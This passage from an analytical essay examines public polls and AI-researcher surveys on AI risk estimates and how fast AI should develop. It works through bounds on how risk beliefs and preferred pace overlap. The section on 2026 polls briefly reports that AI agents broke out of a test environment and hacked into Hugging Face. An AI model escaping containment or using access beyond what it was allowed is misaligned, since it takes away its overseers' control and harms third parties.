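| Men | 45.1% | 29.8% | 53.7% | 60.0% |
| Women | 51.0% | 22.2% | 40.0% | 45.1% |
| Democrats | 48.7% | 27.1% | 54.3% | 56.7% |
| Republicans | 47.0% | 29.0% | 44.6% | 52.7% |
| Age 18–25 | 57.4% | 23.6% | 37.0% | 41.6% |
| Age 65 and over | 44.1% | 20.0% | 46.8% | 54.7% |

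Men see less risk and more benefit in AI than women do, and they are more willing to fund AI research. Different beliefs about AI could therefore explain part of the gap in support for funding, even if men and women weigh risk against benefit in the same way. Weber and colleagues found the same pattern among their students for most kinds of risky activity.

Republicans see slightly less risk and slightly more benefit in AI than Democrats do, but their support for federal funding is almost 10 points lower, so beliefs about AI can't explain the gap. The gap shrinks to 4 points for industry funding, which suggests that much of it probably reflects views about federal spending. Using support for federal funding to measure risk tolerance would therefore wrongly suggest that Democrats are more willing to take risks with AI.

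Older people see less risk than the youngest adults and are more willing to fund research, although they don't expect more benefit. This is what we would expect if people's support depended on how much danger they saw. The AIPI survey found the opposite age gap in concern, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited, against 73% of those 65 and over. Younger voters were also less likely to prefer required safety reviews to voluntary ones (50%, compared with 65% of all voters). In both surveys the more worried age group is also the more cautious one, but that group is the youngest adults in the first survey and the older voters in AIPI's. AIPI interviewed only likely voters, and young people who vote may think differently about AI from those who don't.

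### Polls after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More incidents followed, and in September leading companies called for a slowdown. Pollsters then asked Americans about AI in three national polls.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a change of nearly 4 points, so the 3-point rise is little evidence that opinion changed.

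In the same poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Most respondents (69%) had followed the news that AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown. That news could change someone's view of how fast AI should be developed without changing their p(doom) or their values. Dana, who thought speed added no risk, might favour a slowdown once she heard that rival companies might slow down together.

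CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) provides the clearest sign that people accept AI despite seeing danger. It describes a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet very few wanted to stop AI completely, so most of the worried people must have been willing to let development continue, usually at a slower pace. Respondents also tended to think that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs and that the United States had to develop it faster than China. Some may have valued the benefits enough to accept the danger, while others may have thought that stopping would be more dangerous. But they may have been worried about harms far short of catastrophe, so the poll can't show that they would accept a serious chance of extinction.

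The third poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, asked about the speed of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports that the interviews took place on 24–28 September and that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". Neither report gives Democrats' or Republicans' estimates of the danger, so the gap between them could come from beliefs, values or attitudes to the government's policy.

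People who say "too fast" may not be thinking of catastrophe either. The Los Angeles Times interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the robots in *Terminator* but worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Nationally, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

None of these polls can show whether the incidents changed beliefs, trust or values. A person who read about the attack on Hugging Face might have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, lost faith in OpenAI's promises, or come to dread losing control more. To tell these apart, pollsters would have had to give the same people a joint survey before and after the attack, with an extra question about trust in AI companies.

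## What surveys of AI researchers show

AI researchers have answered questions about both danger and speed in the same survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts has run it since 2016, questioning people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 of them, 15% of those contacted. The journal version of their results came out in October 2025.

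Many questions went only to random subsets of the sample, to keep the survey short. Everyone got the question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, and one of the three wordings of the extinction question.

Researchers also chose how fast AI should advance worldwide over the following five years for them to "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They had to assume that all projects would speed up or slow down together.

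The largest group, 29.9%, chose "somewhat slower", and another 4.8% chose "much slower". Keeping to the current speed was the choice of 26.9%. Of the rest, 22.8% wanted progress to be somewhat faster and 15.6% wanted it to be much faster.

Altogether, 38.4% preferred faster progress and 34.7% slower progress, so 65.3% did not want AI to slow down.

These answers don't measure p*. The question has no option for stopping AI, so the closest answer for a researcher who would refuse AI at any level of risk is "much slower". Someone who, like Dana, thinks AI is dangerous but sees no added risk from speed might choose the current rate or a faster one. The survey did not measure that added risk.

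The assumption that all projects change speed together rules out Fay's reason for wanting faster development, which was that a slowdown might let less careful developers catch up. A researcher who chose "somewhat slower" under that assumption might still oppose a real slowdown that only some companies had to obey.

Researchers' answers also depend on the benefits they expect from AI. A researcher who expects AI to cure cancer has more reason to be optimistic about fast progress than one who expects it to produce better advertising.

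### How many see danger but do not want to slow down

Asked about long-run effects, 57.8% of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. The published totals put limits on the number of these researchers who did not want slower progress.

Among the researchers surveyed, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 34.7% wanted slower progress. The share who gave at least 5% but did not want slower progress is therefore between 23.1% and 57.8%. It is lowest if everyone who wanted slower progress also gave at least 5%, and highest if none of them did.

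If a share a of people give one answer and a share b give another, the share who give both is at least a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of a and b. This assumes that the people who answered each question resemble the whole sample, which random assignment should ensure apart from chance differences.

| Group | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5%, wants slower progress | 34.7% | 0% |
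| At least 5%, does not want slower progress | 23.1% | 57.8% |
| Below 5%, wants slower progress | 0% | 34.7% |
| Below 5%, does not want slower progress | 42.2% | 7.5% |

Both columns produce the same published totals. In the first, belief could explain nearly all of the support for slower progress. Perhaps researchers want to slow down once they put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above about 10%, since 37.8% gave it at least a 10% chance, slightly more than the share who wanted slower progress. In the second, everyone who wants slower progress thinks an extremely bad outcome is less than 5% likely, which would be very odd but is consistent with the totals. If the two answers were unrelated, about 38% of those who want slower progress would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

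The totals give even less information about the 38.4% who wanted faster progress. Anywhere from none to all of them could be among the 57.8% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, since the 42.2% who gave a lower chance could also include them all.

The result also depends on the cut-off. At least 23.1% of researchers put the risk at 5% or more and had no wish to slow AI development, but with a cut-off of 10%, that minimum falls to 3.1%.

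Still, the 23.1% is enough to show that some researchers see a substantial danger and don't want slower progress. Their thresholds aren't necessarily above 5%, since they may think a slowdown wouldn't help or expect other measures to make AI safer. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. At least 35% of the sample must therefore have wanted more safety research but not slower progress.

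Researchers who think public concern about AI rests on misunderstanding may still be concerned themselves. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". By the same arithmetic, at least 13% of the sample held that view while giving extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance or more. Anyone who heard only these researchers' view of other people's concerns might assume they thought the danger was negligible.

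### Expecting both good and bad outcomes

The survey does show how people's estimates of good and bad outcomes relate, because each person gave both in the same question. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48%, or about a third of the whole sample, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Among everyone else, nearly four in five gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Optimism about AI therefore goes with lower estimates of disaster, partly because the probabilities have to add up to 100%, so giving more to good outcomes leaves less for bad ones.

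A net optimist with an estimate of 5% may or may not accept the risk, because the question measures how likely respondents think the good outcomes are, but not how much they value those outcomes compared with avoiding extinction. Ann and Ben could divide the 100% the same way and still have different thresholds.

### What the individual answers could reveal

In their main text, Grace and colleagues report the overall results on risk and pace separately. But they have published the anonymised answers, and AI Impacts released its analysis code in December 2024. The survey asked everyone about AI's long-run effects, so nearly everyone who answered the pace question should also have a risk estimate in the data.

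A researcher could group respondents by their estimates and calculate what share of each group wanted slower progress. This would replace the range of 23.1% to 57.8% with a single figure. It would also show whether respondents who wanted faster progress gave unusually low estimates.

A table of pace by risk estimate would need few assumptions. The analyst would only have to choose where to divide the estimates, and could try several divisions. By contrast, Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts who study the survey's timing predictions must decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

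The data could also help estimate the effect of random error. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction. If the answers measure the same belief with independent errors, the correlation between them shows how much those errors weaken the measured link between belief and preferred pace.

Both conditions are doubtful. One question is conditional on machines outperforming people at everything and the other isn't, so a respondent can reasonably answer them differently. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more certain than they are. The correction would be rough, but ignoring random error would be worse for estimating how much of the disagreement about pace comes from belief.

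Even a perfect table comparing researchers' risk estimates with their preferred pace of progress wouldn't show how much risk they would accept. Suppose 60% of those who put the risk above 10% wanted slower progress, compared with 20% of those who put it lower. The other 40% of the first group might tolerate more risk, expect larger benefits, or think that slowing down wouldn't reduce the danger. Only a survey that asked the same people about all of these could distinguish these explanations.

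### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main figures. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which they analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

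| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| General extinction question: median | 5% | 10% |
| General extinction question: mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave at least 10%, all three wordings combined | about 47% | 51% |
| Wanted slower progress | 34.7% | 34% |
| Wanted "much slower" progress | 4.8% | 9% |
| Preferred the current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Wanted faster progress | 38.4% | 34% |

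The median doubled, but opinion changed much less. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change. The share who gave at least 10% rose by about four points, which took it past half, and the mean rose by about two points.

Support for slower progress did not rise, though more people chose the strongest option. The share who wanted faster progress fell by about four points. This is consistent with slightly higher estimates of the danger making a few researchers less keen on speed. But the two waves surveyed different samples, so nobody can check whether the people whose estimates rose also changed their minds about pace.

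"Current speed" may also have meant something different by the second wave. If researchers thought AI was progressing faster in December 2024 than in October 2023, someone who wanted the same actual pace both times would have switched from "current speed" to "somewhat slower" without changing their values or their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

The newer totals show little more than the old ones about how many researchers both see a substantial risk and don't want slower progress. Portfolio's three figures for pace add up to 97%, so any calculation is approximate. 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 63% chose the current speed or a faster one, so at least 14% must have done both. The 34% who wanted faster progress could all be among the 49% whose estimates were below 10%.

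The results were more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate both the incidents of 2026 and the calls by leading AI companies for a slowdown.

### Who took part and how they understood the questions

About 15% of the invited researchers responded to the 2023 survey, and they might be unusually worried about AI. Of those who responded, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If every non-respondent would have given less than 5%, the share among all invited researchers would be 8.7% (0.15 × 57.8%). If every non-respondent would have given at least 5%, it would be 93.7%.

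Neither extreme is likely, but a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents would change the conclusion about overlap. If 30% of non-respondents would have given 5% or more, the share among all invited researchers would be about 34%. If non-respondents' views on pace also matched those of respondents, the smallest possible overlap would fall from 23.1% to zero.

Grace and colleagues reply that they designed the survey to avoid attracting only people with strong views. They paid participants and revealed little about the subject before people agreed to take part. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and only about 10% of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. The 15% response rate is also normal for a large survey, since an analysis they cite predicts about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited.

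This makes a large bias less likely, but it doesn't show how non-respondents would have answered. Researchers can compare respondents and non-respondents on known characteristics, such as where they published, but not on their opinions, which only respondents gave. People can also worry about AI without having thought about it extensively.

The survey's funding may also raise suspicion, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the 2023 wave, have both financed work to reduce risks from AI. The questions and anonymised data are public, so sceptics can check the results.

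The survey divided its questions among random subsets of researchers, so only 1,321 of the 2,778 answered the general extinction question, which has caused some confusion. AI Impacts replies that the other wordings and the question about long-run effects covered similar outcomes, and that all four versions gave medians of 5% or 10%. This is a good answer to the criticism that the figure comes from a small, selected part of the sample, but it does not address whether people who skipped the entire survey would have agreed.

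The effect of wording is harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues accept that if small differences in wording change the answers a lot, any single figure is less likely to be accurate. Low-probability examples sharply reduced the public's estimates, and they acknowledge that researchers might be affected too, though they think technical training may make researchers less susceptible. If examples reduced the share of researchers giving at least 5% to below 34.7%, the totals would no longer guarantee that any of them both gave such an estimate and preferred not to slow down.

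Another objection is that AI researchers are not trained forecasters, so their estimates may be wrong. This matters to a government trying to judge the danger, but much less for explaining researchers' own views on the speed of AI development, since people act on what they believe.

A more serious limitation is that the sample comes from people who publish. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 wave think it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these venues. These employees have more influence over the pace of development than most academics do. They may also know more about the latest systems and have more to gain from faster progress, so we can't infer from the survey whether their beliefs and preferences are related in the same way as other researchers'.

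### Other groups of experts

Estimates depend heavily on which experts a survey includes. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They were attending a summit on existential security and had agreed to share their answers publicly, so they are a poor sample of AI researchers in general. If the risk were 25%, even people willing to accept a fairly high chance of catastrophe would often refuse it.

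Published researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Beliefs that vary this much could explain disagreements about AI, but the range doesn't show that they do.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts found that those least concerned about AI safety were familiar with the fewest safety concepts, which may help explain why experts' beliefs differ. The least concerned might worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who already think the danger is remote may not bother to read about it, in which case teaching them the concepts might change little. A randomised experiment that taught the concepts to half of a sample could test this, provided it measured how much risk participants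 would accept as well as how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

AI researchers appear much less worried about existential risk when asked for their main concern. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in response to an open question. This doesn't contradict the Expert Survey, since a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation first because it is already happening. Like a rating of concern, the answer depends on how likely a problem seems and how much the person cares about it, but it also depends on how the problem compares with all the others.

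Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, of whom 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. "Plausibly" can cover a wide range of probabilities, so people who think the chance is 1% and people who think it is 50% could both have agreed.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small October 2026 survey by the publication Cybernews of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Nearly 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run. At least 12% must have given both answers.

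Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle appears to be describing the same survey. If so, more than one in ten chose to stop, an option the Expert Survey did not offer. The results can't show whether researchers have become more cautious since 2024, because chance alone could move results from 103 people by nearly ten points and the question about pace differs from the Expert Survey's.

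Experts may also accept AI more readily because they expect more benefit from it. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Brauner and colleagues found a similar gap in Germany.

Open letters are no better than polls at separating these reasons, because a signature doesn't show why someone signed. One researcher could sign the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" because they think catastrophe is 30% likely. Another might think it is only 2% likely but find even that risk unacceptable. A third, like Dana, might see no point in slowing down alone but support a slowdown that includes rivals.

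### Whether experts disagree about facts or values

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people who disagreed about AI comes closest to explaining a dispute between experts. It found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts. The concerned group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

The two groups' estimates are so far apart that the groups could reach opposite conclusions even if they had the same values. If everyone in both groups accepted risks of up to 1%, the sceptics would accept AI and the concerned group would refuse it. The same holds for any shared threshold between 0.1% and 25%.

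By contrast, the two groups' 1,000-year forecasts, which covered a wider set of bad outcomes, were close, at 40% and 30%. If both groups had the same threshold for acceptable risk, they would disagree about whether to accept AI only if that threshold lay between the two estimates. Sceptics who care about the distant future as much as the next few decades might therefore have nearly as much reason to refuse AI as the other group, unless they think there will be time to make it safer.

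The forecasts do not measure either group's threshold. With an estimate of 0.1%, the sceptics would accept AI whether they would tolerate a 20% risk for the sake of its benefits or nothing above 0.2%. The difference would matter if new evidence raised their estimates to, say, 1%, because only those with the 20% threshold would still accept AI.
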